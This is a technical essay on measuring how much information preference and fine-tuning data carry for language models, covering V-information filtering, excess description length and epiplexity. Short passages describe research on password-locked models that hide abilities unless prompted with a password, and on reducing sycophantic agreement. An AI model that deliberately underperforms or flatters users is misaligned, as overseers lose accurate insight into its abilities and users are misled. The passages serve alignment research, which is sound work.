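| Full text, beyond the text with lengths made equal | 0.073 |

A predictor that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time extracts about 0.12 bits per label. If both figures are 65%, it extracts about 0.066 bits. Knowing only which comment was longer, and by how much, thus provides more than half the bits that T5-base could extract from the words.

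The first three rows of the table also illustrate how computation adds usable information. By the definition of the conditional form, the length difference and the text together contain $0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135$ bits, against 0.117 for the text alone. Length is a function of the text, so an observer with unlimited computation would gain nothing from receiving it separately. T5-base apparently does gain, perhaps because it is poor at counting words, though the gap of 0.018 bits is not far above the tolerance. The figure for equalised lengths also needs some caution, because repetition in a response reveals that it was originally the shorter one.

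In the helpfulness part of HH, length alone gave 0.037 bits and the text added 0.079, so length accounts for about a third of the total, compared with about half on SHP. UltraFeedback contained only 0.0247 usable bits per pair for T5-base, roughly what a predictor with 59% accuracy extracts. Almost all of this information was in the English text. Words in other languages contributed 0.0003 bits, and the researchers noticed that many of the multilingual examples were poor translations.

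Word rarity and profanity mattered less than one might expect. The rarity of a comment's words gave 0.006 bits on SHP as a whole, which is below the tolerance, although it passed the test on forums such as askscience. A list of 1,383 profane words was useful but not sufficient for predicting the label on HH's harmlessness pairs. The researchers welcomed this result, because if profanity alone determined every label, the dataset would reflect a very crude idea of harm.

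One test also checks the method. UltraFeedback's labels are computed from GPT-4's scores, so the text should add no information about the label once a predictor has the difference between the scores. Using the larger model, Flan-T5-XL, the text was estimated to add 0.0026 bits.

### Filtering by PVI

Zhang, Behzad and their co-authors then dropped training pairs with negative PVI, trained Mistral-7B on the rest with DPO, and tested the model on unfiltered held-out pairs. Preference accuracy is the share of those held-out pairs on which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Reward accuracy compares the two responses' DPO rewards instead, so it measures whether training raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

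| Dataset | Pairs kept | Number of pairs | Preference accuracy | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-harmless | All | 43,000 | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| HH-harmless | PVI not negative | 35,000 | 64.6% | 73.5% |
| HH-harmless | Random selection | 35,000 | 60.7% | 71.4% |
| UltraFeedback | All | 61,000 | 55.1% | 72.4% |
| UltraFeedback | PVI not negative | 34,000 | 55.5% | 71.0% |

On HH-harmless, the filter gave about four points higher preference accuracy and about two points higher reward accuracy than random removal. The filtered model was also much less likely to continue past its own reply and invent further turns of the conversation. However, the gain in reward accuracy over using all the data was under one point, and the results have no error bars.

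On UltraFeedback, the filter removed 44% of the pairs. One measure improved by 0.4 points and the other worsened by 1.4. Training on fewer pairs still saves compute, but the experiment did not include a random subset of the same size for comparison, so the result may be due to redundancy in the data rather than PVI. T5-base may also be too weak a predictor to choose which pairs to drop. With only 0.0247 bits of V-information, it would mispredict a large share of correctly labeled pairs.

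When the researchers divided UltraFeedback into five groups of 12,000 pairs by PVI, DPO's reward accuracy was highest on the middle and upper-middle groups and lowest on the lowest-PVI group, so more usable information per pair improved accuracy only up to a point.

The most visible change in a model's behaviour came from filtering the data by response length, without PVI. The researchers had used V-information to identify length as a feature worth investigating, but a word count was enough to filter by it. They removed every SHP pair in which one response was more than twice as long as the other, which cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000. After DPO, Mistral-7B's average response fell from 108.8 words to 56.6. Preference accuracy on held-out labels dropped by only 0.11 percentage points, so it barely reflected a change that any user would notice.

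### Later tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these preference experiments on a model newer than Mistral-7B. The closest later work applies V-information to other kinds of data.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated PVI with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Etsy product listings. The label was whether GPT-5-mini, acting as a shopping agent, would select the product. Listings written after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 more usable bits about that decision than earlier ones. The procedure appears to work with a larger model, but the labels are an AI's choices among goods. Frey and Ethayarajh also note that fine-tuning such a model is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in its family.

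Filtering results are mixed. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reports that removing 10–30% of the training data by PVI lowered text classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.76%. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) kept the examples with the lowest PVI, on the theory that difficult examples teach more. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three question-answering datasets, and random selection often matched or beat selection by PVI and by four other measures of difficulty. This doesn't contradict the gain on HH-harmless, where low-PVI pairs were removed, but it is evidence against treating PVI as a general measure of an example's value. They also note that calculating PVI takes two full training runs.

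It is also uncertain how well PVI scores transfer from one model to another. Ethayarajh and his co-authors found correlations above 0.8 between different models' scores on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, which contains less usable information than SNLI. Preference data contain even less, and a current model may easily predict the preference in a pair that misleads T5-base.

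### High scores and artifacts

A pair can have a high PVI because one response is better in the way the annotators cared about, or because it is longer and longer responses usually win. In an extreme case, the predictor can use only length, and the longer response wins 65% of the time. Removing every pair with negative PVI would then strengthen the length artifact, because the longer response would win in every remaining pair.

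Actual predictors also use the words, so the effect is weaker, but the danger is real. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated surface features of this kind and found that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

Conditional V-information helps by separating what length explains from what the rest of the text explains. But researchers must first think of the feature and then decide whether it is an artifact, because the number of bits in length is the same whether length is a distraction or part of what people value. Annotators sometimes prefer the longer answer because it contains more of what the user needs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and co-authors in which balancing the lengths in the training data weakened the link between reward and length, but also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate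 on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

A reward model can also rely on length when length does not help predict the labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the labels at random. When half are swapped, the labels are random and no feature has any V-information about them. Yet the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. The preference for length in this case must have come from the starting model and the training procedure, so measuring the dataset's V-information could not have revealed it.

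### Negative scores, errors and minority judgements

Some pairs with negative PVI are labelling mistakes. Zhang, Behzad and their co-authors read the eight HH-harmless pairs with the lowest scores and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one, a user wants tips on stealing from the cash register at work. The response marked as less harmful offers a comprehensive guide, while the other asks whether the user is trying to get caught and fired. The pair's PVI is −1.92, which means T5-base gave the recorded label a probability of about 13%. Removing this pair would plausibly help a model learn not to assist with theft.

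V-information is more sensitive to random label errors than accuracy. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best held-out accuracy. The models mostly kept choosing the same responses, but with less confidence. For the predictor that is right 80% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels lowers its agreement with them to 62%. Its best guess for each pair stays the same, but the usable information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.04.

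Many disagreements are not errors, however. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual judgements in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a hand-checked sample, most disagreements came from differences in taste, such as how much detail a response should give, or from vague prompts. Some concerned values more directly, as when a MultiPref user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some.

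Ideally, a predictor would give each side of a divided pair a probability near 0.5, so that neither label would have a PVI far below zero. But the reward models that Zhang, Wang and their co-authors trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct were about as decisive on divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. If such a model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.8, a label for the other response has a PVI of −1.32, whether the annotator preferred that response or selected it by mistake.

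A developer who drops every example with a negative score will therefore remove minority judgements along with mistakes. PVI can't distinguish the two, and most datasets lack the information needed to do so. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per pair or a single consensus label. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes using information about annotators' backgrounds to separate systematic disagreement from noise, but most developers never collected it. A low score may also reflect a nearly arbitrary judgement. When Wu had 50 people compare responses from HH-RLHF, they matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

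### What V-information leaves out

None of these experiments measured values in the sense of the first section. The filtering tests measured agreement with held-out labels from the same dataset, and no one gave the trained Mistral models value-laden choices on unfamiliar prompts. A model could agree more often with HH-harmless labels because it had become more concerned about harm, or because it had learned which phrases tend to occur in the winning response.

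Conditional V-information could be applied more directly to values. For example, if annotators recorded which response in each pair was more candid, a researcher could estimate how many bits of information candour provides about the preference label, and how many more the text adds. The profanity test on HH-harmless is a crude version of this. Such a study would show how much the labels depend on candour, but not whether a model trained on them becomes more candid elsewhere. The researcher would also need a list of values to check.

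V-information also doesn't measure what training adds to the starting model. If a starting model could already predict the labels with 80% accuracy, their V-information would still be 0.28 bits, though there would be little left to learn from them. V-information can also miss what a model learns from demonstrations, where $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the text of the response. It compares a copy of the model that sees the prompts with one that trains on the responses alone. If every response admits what the assistant does not know, both copies learn to produce the admission, so it adds nothing to the difference between them. A value that the demonstrations express regardless of the prompt could therefore have a V-information of zero.

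Even when a label depends on the input, V-information describes the best predictor in the family, not the system someone ends up using. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) constructs two systems with one bit of V-information each, but one classifies every case correctly and the other only half.

The definition also doesn't count the computation needed to find the best predictor. In the first section's example, a developer flipped preference labels according to a string generated from a secret 128-bit key. Suppose each pair has a serial number and the generator can quickly compute the bit for any number, as common ciphers can. A large enough network could store the key in its weights, undo each flip and predict the original preference. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains all settings of that network's weights, the labels still have 0.28 bits of V-information each, although no feasible training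 run would find the right setting.

An actual estimate for these labels would be near zero, because it depends on what fine-tuning finds. But we could not tell from the estimate whether the information was absent or fine-tuning had failed to find it. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Two datasets may have the same V-information even if a model can learn the rule in one from a hundred pairs but needs a hundred thousand for the other. Hewitt and his co-authors state that V-information does not measure the number of examples needed to learn a predictor. They contrast it with a method by Elena Voita and Ivan Titov, which counts the bits needed to transmit the predictor as well as the labels.

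## Bits absorbed during fine-tuning: excess description length

Excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits a model absorbs from a dataset during fine-tuning, counting only information that helps it predict new examples from the same source. Unlike V-information, which compares two finished predictors, EDL follows a single model through its training, so it reflects how well the model predicted the data at the start and how quickly its predictions improved. Donoway and colleagues introduced the measure in January 2026, building on prequential coding, which Voita and Titov had also used.

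### Sending labels with a model that is still learning

Alice has 1,000 preference pairs with their labels, and Bob has the same pairs without the labels. They hold identical copies of the starting model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seed. Alice sends the labels as follows:

1. She encodes the first label with the model's prediction for the first pair.
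2. Bob decodes the label with the same prediction from his copy.
3. Both train their copies on the labelled pair, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat these steps for each remaining pair.

If $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the model's weights after $i-1$ examples, the whole message takes

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. With batches, Alice encodes every label in a batch before either of them updates the model. At the end Bob has the labels and also the trained model, although Alice never sent a single weight. If she trained for several passes, Bob can repeat the later ones at no cost, because he already has the labels. A researcher can therefore read the code length off an ordinary training log by adding up the losses from the first pass.

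This total mixes what the model learned with noise that no model could learn. If the best possible predictor needs 0.72 bits per label, the total grows by at least that much for every new pair, even after the model stops learning.

### Subtracting the noise

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, dealt with this by plotting a model's loss on new data against the number of training examples. The prequential code length is the area under that curve. Their surplus description length is only the area between the curve and the unavoidable noise:

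$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big[L(i) - H(Y \mid X)\big],$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss at step $i$. Nobody knows the entropy of real labels, so in practice a researcher picks a tolerance and counts the loss above it.

Whitney and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on the size of the dataset. In one of their examples, the label indicates whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions in a string is odd. One learner gets a noisy copy of the label, and another gets the string. The first predicts better when there are few examples, but with somewhat more examples than the string has bits, the second can infer the secret positions and predict perfectly, so the ranking reverses.

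A developer has a finite dataset and does not know the best loss that training could reach. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the loss that the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, actually reaches on held-out examples:

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Suppose the loss on Alice's 1,000 pairs falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.6 bits per label over one pass, and the final model's test loss is 0.6 bits, the loss of a predictor that is always 85% sure and right 85% of the time. The average loss during the pass is 0.8 bits, so Alice sends 800 bits. The final model would need 600 bits to encode 1,000 new labels. The EDL is the difference, 200 bits.

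If the best reachable loss were 0.5, the surplus over the same 1,000 pairs would be 300 bits. EDL can exceed this surplus only through sampling error. Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference between the two per example approaches zero if the trained model's loss approaches the best reachable loss as data accumulate, though the total difference can still grow.

EDL handles several cases that V-information does not. If the starting model already predicts the labels as well as it ever will, its loss stays flat and the EDL is zero. If the loss falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.6 and then stops falling, the EDL is 20 bits for a rule that takes 100 pairs to learn and 20,000 bits for one that takes 100,000, although the V-information is 0.4 bits per label in both cases. EDL also counts what the model learns from a habit that every demonstration shares regardless of the prompt, such as admitting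 ignorance. A high EDL means that the model had a lot to learn, but the dataset may still have been an inefficient way to teach it.

### Negative values and the choice of optimiser

Each label is new to the model when Alice encodes it, so its expected cost is the model's current loss on the whole population of examples. The expected EDL is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{i-1}) - L(\theta^*)\big],$$

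which adds up how much worse than the final model the model was at each step. Donoway and colleagues prove that this cannot be negative if the training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution and no update raises the population loss on average. Too high a learning rate can break the second condition, and so can overfitting. If Alice keeps training until the test loss climbs to 0.9, the EDL is 800 − 900 = −100 bits.

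A single measurement also contains sampling noise. With 1,000 test pairs and well-calibrated predictions, the standard error on the 200 bits would be about 36.

The training procedure affects the result even when the final model is equally good. With a much lower learning rate, the loss might fall only from 1.0 to 0.9 during the first pass and reach 0.6 after several more. Alice would then send 950 bits, and the EDL would be 350. The slower optimiser scores higher on the same data because it needed more of the labels spelled out. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as a feature, since procedures do differ in how efficiently they extract information. It does mean that comparing two datasets requires the same starting model and the same procedure, and a learning rate that suits one dataset may still be too low for the other. (Requential coding, which Finzi and colleagues use to estimate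 epiplexity, encodes the trained model instead of the labels.)

### Preference labels and demonstration tokens

The preference pairs in the example gave the model 0.2 bits each. Demonstrations can give far more, because Alice has to send every token of the response. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations of 300 tokens each, the loss falls linearly from 1.2 to 1.0 bits per token, and the test loss is 1.0. The message takes 330,000 bits, and encoding the same responses with the final model would take 300,000. The EDL is therefore 30,000 bits, 150 times as much as for 1,000 preference pairs.

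Experiments on password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, show a similar difference. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that eight worked solutions restored most of a model's hidden performance on the MATH dataset. Restoring performance on the multiple-choice test MMLU took more examples. The speaker's explanation is that each one contains "basically just one token of information."

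EDL is harder to apply to preference training than the example suggests. Donoway and colleagues analyse supervised fine-tuning and say that preference optimisation needs further work. Encoding each label with the probability that DPO assigns to it would miss what the model had learned before preference training, because that probability always starts at one half. The first label would take a full bit to encode even if the model already strongly favoured the chosen responses. Asking the starting model to judge which response is better would avoid this problem, but the result would describe how the model judges responses, which may differ from how it writes them.

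### Four simplified cases

Donoway and colleagues work through several toy models, and four of them bear on alignment data.

If labels are random, nothing about them carries over to new examples, so the EDL should be zero. This assumes that the starting model is roughly calibrated. A model that initially assigns a 90% probability to the longer response winning has an average loss of 1.74 bits per random label, and training it to assign 50% produces a positive EDL. The training has corrected the model's expectation, which could matter if the expectation reflected a value. Training for many passes on random labels can instead lower the EDL, since a model that memorises them may assign high probability to the wrong labels on new examples.

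Rare situations add little to the EDL, because a rule that saves $\Delta$ bits per example on a fraction $\pi$ of the data lowers the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$. Suppose candour and tact conflict in 1% of Alice's 1,000 pairs, and the model learns to predict the labels on those pairs 0.4 bits better. These roughly ten pairs add at most 4 bits to the EDL, well within the sampling error of 36 bits. A researcher who can identify such pairs could compute their EDL separately, but would need many more of them to measure it. This is a serious problem for measuring what a model learns about values, because most requests to an assistant do not involve a conflict between them.

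Coverage matters when a dataset has to teach many separate things. In this toy model, a dataset draws at random from $K$ concepts, and a single example of a concept lowers the loss on that concept by $\Delta$. After $n$ examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] \approx K\Delta\big[1 - (1 + n/K)e^{-n/K}\big].$$

With 100 topics and a saving of 1 bit each, 10 examples give an EDL of about half a bit, 179 give 53 bits and 500 give 96 bits. Early on, most test questions cover topics the model hasn't seen, so its test loss stays high and EDL stays low. For $K$ topics, EDL per example peaks at about $1.79K$ examples, when the model has seen roughly 83% of the topics. A small pilot dataset could therefore make a broad set of principles look unlearnable.

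A model usually learns format before substance. The layout of a response is simple and recurs in every demonstration, so it can account for most of the EDL early in training. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand. This works for arithmetic, but in a response that advises someone whether to report a colleague, the ethical judgement may be spread over several paragraphs, making it much harder to decide which tokens to score.

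### How much one label can teach

Another toy model concerns a learner that considers $m$ rules equally likely. Donoway and colleagues argue that a single binary label can give this learner many more bits about the rule than the label itself contains, but the assumptions of their proposition rule this out. They assume that exactly one rule predicts the label that occurs, and that the same number of rules predicts each possible label. Each label therefore has exactly one rule, and there are as many rules as labels. With two labels there are two rules, so observing the label gives only 1 bit about which rule is correct.

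The mutual information between a label and a rule cannot exceed the label's entropy. This limit applies to the average, so a single surprising label can still carry many bits. Suppose 1,023 of 1,024 equally likely rules predict that response A will win, and one predicts B. If B wins, the label carries 10 bits and identifies the rule. But the learner gives B only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning, and a win for A provides almost no information, so the average is about 0.011 bits per label.

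A single bit can have a very large effect. In the experiment by Blank and colleagues, reversing every label nearly eliminated a student model's sycophantic agreement. A learner that had narrowed the possibilities to the original labelling rule and its reverse could choose between them after one label, absorbing 1 bit.

### Eliciting and teaching

A bit can have a large effect when the model already has an ability and only needs a cue to use it. Donoway and colleagues call this elicitation and distinguish it from teaching, where training has to build the ability. The companion paper, *Bits That Count* (2026), used EDL to compare the two on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance. Often, a few bits in one example were enough for a model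 to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

Donoway and colleagues preview results from Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models in which EDL per token fell steadily with dataset size during elicitation but rose at first during teaching, as expected from the coverage example. They also tested whether prior knowledge caused the difference. When they first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, a later multiplication task changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

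*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited the number of trainable parameters instead of the data. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, which hold at most 400 bytes at 32 bits each, recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters.

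Limits of this kind also appear with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. According to Donoway and colleagues, LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, and more than 1 bit in teaching. The elicitation threshold is probably not a storage limit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning can store 3.95 bits per parameter, so unless adapters hold far less, they fall behind in elicitation long before they are full. Donoway and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

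None of these tasks tested values. But pretraining data includes arguments for many moral positions, so a fine-tuning dataset may only need to indicate which one to favour. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes a similar claim about alignment training in general. If this is right, a dataset could change a model's values a great deal and still rank near the bottom by EDL.

### What prequential regret bounds

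EDL has units of bits, but that does not by itself show that those bits describe the change in the model's weights. A recent theorem makes a connection of this kind for a related quantity. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study prequential regret, which subtracts the final model's code length for the training labels themselves:

$$R = L_{\text{preq}} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta^*}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

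Suppose Alice makes further passes until the loss on her 1,000 training labels is 0.1 bits each, while the test loss stays at 0.6. The regret is then 800 − 100 = 700 bits, compared with an EDL of 200. The 500-bit difference is the gap of 0.5 bits between test and training loss, multiplied by 1,000 labels, and it reflects what the model has memorised about these particular labels.

The theorem states that expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights, provided the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as one could infer for them from the weights. For a deterministic procedure, the expected description length is the average number of bits needed to specify the weights to someone who knows the inputs and the procedure but not the labels. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold when the model fits its training labels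 almost perfectly and many other sets of labels would have produced the same weights. They cannot check it directly, and it looks demanding, because with a fixed seed, changing even one label normally changes the weights slightly.

Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance, while an earlier estimate of the information in the weights reached only 0.25 for the gap in loss. Some correlation is built in, since regret equals EDL plus the loss gap times the number of examples. The tests did not include transformers or language. A preference run that stops after one pass, at 0.6 bits per label, is also far from the near-perfect fit that the theorem assumes.

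### Which features a model adopts as data grow

Neither regret nor EDL identifies the features behind a model's predictions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use prequential coding to predict them. Their theory treats training as a search for the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost,

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to learn the rule and $N$ is the number of examples. To estimate $L(p)$, they train a network on data in which only one feature predicts the label, then add up its excess loss before it converges, much as EDL does.

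Because the second term grows with $N$, a simple but inaccurate rule is cheapest for a small dataset, and a more complex rule becomes worthwhile later. With invented figures for preference data, the switches might look like this:

| Rule | Bits to learn | Bits per label afterwards | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response wins | 20 | 0.93 | Up to about 850 pairs |
| The more helpful response wins | 200 | 0.72 | From about 850 to 280,000 pairs |
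| Helpfulness, adjusted for these annotators' habits | 20,000 | 0.65 | Beyond about 280,000 pairs |

As the amount of data grows, the learner first relies less on an artifact and later picks up details that would not apply to other annotators. A developer who wants a model to learn helpfulness could therefore have too much data as well as too little.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A network had to tell small digits from large ones and could rely on the digit's shape, its colour or a watermark. The colour was easy to learn but unreliable, and the watermarks were predictive but took many examples to learn. Networks switched from colour to shape sooner when the colour was noisier, and from shape to watermarks later when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, but the switches were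 gradual, whereas the theory predicts sudden ones.

These networks started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, so a model adopts them with less data. If so, the switching points for alignment data would depend heavily on the starting model. A model that already represents helpfulness well might need only a few pairs to switch from length to helpfulness, but it might also learn the annotators' habits sooner.

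EDL would count those habits in full, because they help predict new labels from the same annotators and the definition requires a test set from the same distribution as the training data. But value transmission concerns prompts unlike those in training. Training on the scenarios that Kutasov and colleagues built to resemble their evaluation did not improve results on held-out audits. Those scenarios could still have a substantial EDL, because training presumably made the model better at predicting responses in scenarios of that type. Using unfamiliar prompts as the test set would not solve the problem. The subtraction would then compare code lengths for two different kinds of data, which could differ just because one kind is harder to predict.

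## Epiplexity: structure a learner can extract with limited compute

Epiplexity is the length of the program that best describes a dataset within a limit on computation. It is meant to count the structure that a learner with that much computation could extract, and to exclude what would look like noise to it. Finzi and colleagues introduced the measure in January 2026. Unlike EDL, which describes a single training run, epiplexity describes the data relative to a compute budget. Researchers have tested it on pretraining data and on games, with mildly encouraging results, but none of the tests was about values.

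### Definition

Like sophistication, epiplexity divides a description of the data into a model and the remaining detail. The model is a program $P$ that must do two things within $T$ steps: calculate the probability of any dataset it receives, and generate random datasets with those same probabilities. Among all such programs, the best one minimises its own length plus the average code length of the data:

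$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P} \big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)] \big\}.$$

The epiplexity is the length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^\star|$. The time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits still needed to encode the data given the program, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P^\star(X)]$.

Here $X$ is an entire dataset, drawn at random from some source. The code length is an average over all the datasets the source could have produced, so a program gains nothing by storing one of them. In the conditional version, $S_T(Y \mid X)$, the program takes an input $X$, such as a prompt, and predicts only $Y$, such as the response.

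The time limit gives a more sensible result than sophistication for the million decisions that followed from 4,000 bits of principles. Sophistication counted the principles as noise, because a short model could cover every possible list of principles at once. Calculating a probability with that model would mean trying up to $2^{4000}$ lists, which is impossible within any realistic time limit. The principles therefore have to be part of the program, unless some fast program can work them out from the decisions while wasting almost no bits. Given the cases, the decisions have an epiplexity of about 4,000 bits. Their time-bounded entropy is close to zero if $T$ is somewhat above $10^{20}$ steps, but about 722,000 bits if $T$ is $10^{18}$, which is too few steps for deliberation.

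### Noise, simple patterns and pseudorandom data

Finzi and colleagues work out what the definition gives for three kinds of $n$-bit string.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | $n$ | a small constant | about $n$ |
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | 1 | a small constant | a small constant |
| Pseudorandom string from a random $k$-bit key | $k$ | close to a small constant | about $n$ |

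A very short program assigns every string of coin flips the probability $2^{-n}$, and no program can do better. A short program also covers both possible strings of the alternating pattern.

The pseudorandom case needs a theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the generator's output from coin flips. For a secure generator, $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $k$. For an observer limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

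$$H(X) > n - 2 - n\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S(X) \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The proof turns any good compressor into a test. At most $2^{n-t}$ strings can have a code at least $t$ bits shorter than $n$, so a string of coin flips has one with probability at most $2^{-t}$. If a fast program gave the generator's outputs such short codes noticeably more often, it would tell them apart from coin flips, and the generator would not be secure. Summing over $t$ shows that the average saving is at most about $1 + n\varepsilon$ bits. The program for coin flips already achieves a total of $n$ plus a constant, which leaves almost no room for epiplexity.

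This result assumes that the key is random. If the key is fixed, the program can contain it. In the first section's example, a 128-bit key encrypted the labels of about 260,000 preference pairs. Suppose the program can use the 80% predictor without adding to its length. Adding the key makes the program 128 bits longer and the code for the labels about 72,000 bits shorter, so the best program includes the key. The key then counts as structure by definition, although no feasible learner could find it.

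Finzi and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit. Their data consist of pairs $(x, F_K(x))$, where $F_K$ is a function that looks random to anyone without the key $K$. A program that contains the key describes these data well. They use a counting argument over short programs to show that, for at least one key, no program shorter than about $\log n$ bits does as well. The epiplexity for that key is therefore at least of order $\log n$. This guarantee is very weak, since the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. They also don't identify the key.

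Both theorems assume that one-way functions exist. These functions are quick to compute, but no efficient procedure can invert them more than a negligible fraction of the time. Cryptography relies on the same assumption, but nobody has proved it.

When comparing their measure with V-information, Finzi and colleagues say that a single limit covers both training and prediction. This is true of their estimators, which use the compute budget for actual training runs. But the formal definition limits only how long the program runs, not the search needed to find it, so it has the same gap as V-information in the fixed-key case.

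### The area under the loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice the candidates are neural networks. Finzi and colleagues measure the information needed to reproduce a network's training, because the file size of the weights would greatly overstate what a large network has learned from a small dataset. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations, and using it to encode a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens takes another $2N\mathcal{D}$. They train networks of many sizes and, for each compute budget, select the size and amount of training that give the shortest total description.

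The estimator that takes less compute is the area under the loss curve above the final loss. This is the prequential regret from the previous section, but for a network that starts from random weights. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time.

This estimate needs only a training log, but it subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may not run within the time limit.

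There is also a conceptual problem. A program could consist of an untrained network and instructions to train it on the data while calculating the data's probability. The data's code length under this program is the whole area under the loss curve. If the training set is as large as the dataset, this area equals the estimated epiplexity plus the data's code length under the final network. When totals are equal, the definition selects the shorter program, and this program stays short however much the network learns. Showing that the learned structure belongs in the program requires a way to describe the trained network in fewer bits.

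### Requential coding

Requential coding provides such a description. It transmits a network by transmitting choices among samples that the network itself generates. Alice and Bob start with identical copies of an untrained student, and Alice also has a teacher that she trains on real data. They then repeat these steps:

1. Both use a shared random seed to produce the same list of candidate batches from the student.
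2. Alice chooses a candidate by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. She sends Bob its position in the list.
4. Both train their copies of the student on that candidate.

Suppose the student refuses a certain request in half of its samples and the teacher would refuse in 80%. If Alice accepts every refusal and a quarter of the other candidates, 80% of the accepted samples are refusals. The ideal cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities $Q$ to the student's probabilities $P$,

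$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P) = 0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Prequential coding would use the student's predictions to encode an actual response, which takes 1 bit for whether it refuses. Once the student also refuses 80% of the time, the divergence is zero, but prequential coding would still need 0.72 bits. Alice saves bits because Bob needs only a sample that is typical of the teacher, not a particular one.

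Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the full method and prove that the expected cost of each step is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P) + 2\log_2\big(1 + \mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)\big) + 5.21 \text{ bits}.$$

The result is a code for a working model, unlike the area under the loss curve, and decoding it takes about as long as ordinary training. Its length plus the length of the code for the data is an upper bound on the shortest total description length. It does not bound epiplexity, because a better program might divide the total differently between model and data. The code describes the student rather than the teacher.

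A researcher can measure the code length by sampling directly from the teacher, without searching for acceptable candidates. This takes about 2.33 times as many operations as ordinary training, and Finzi and colleagues found it 2 to 10 times slower in practice than the simpler estimate. Sending an actual model could take prohibitively long, because the number of candidates Alice must examine grows exponentially with the divergence. On the datasets Finzi and colleagues tried, the area under the loss curve was typically several times larger than the requential estimate, but the two usually ranked similar datasets in a similar order.

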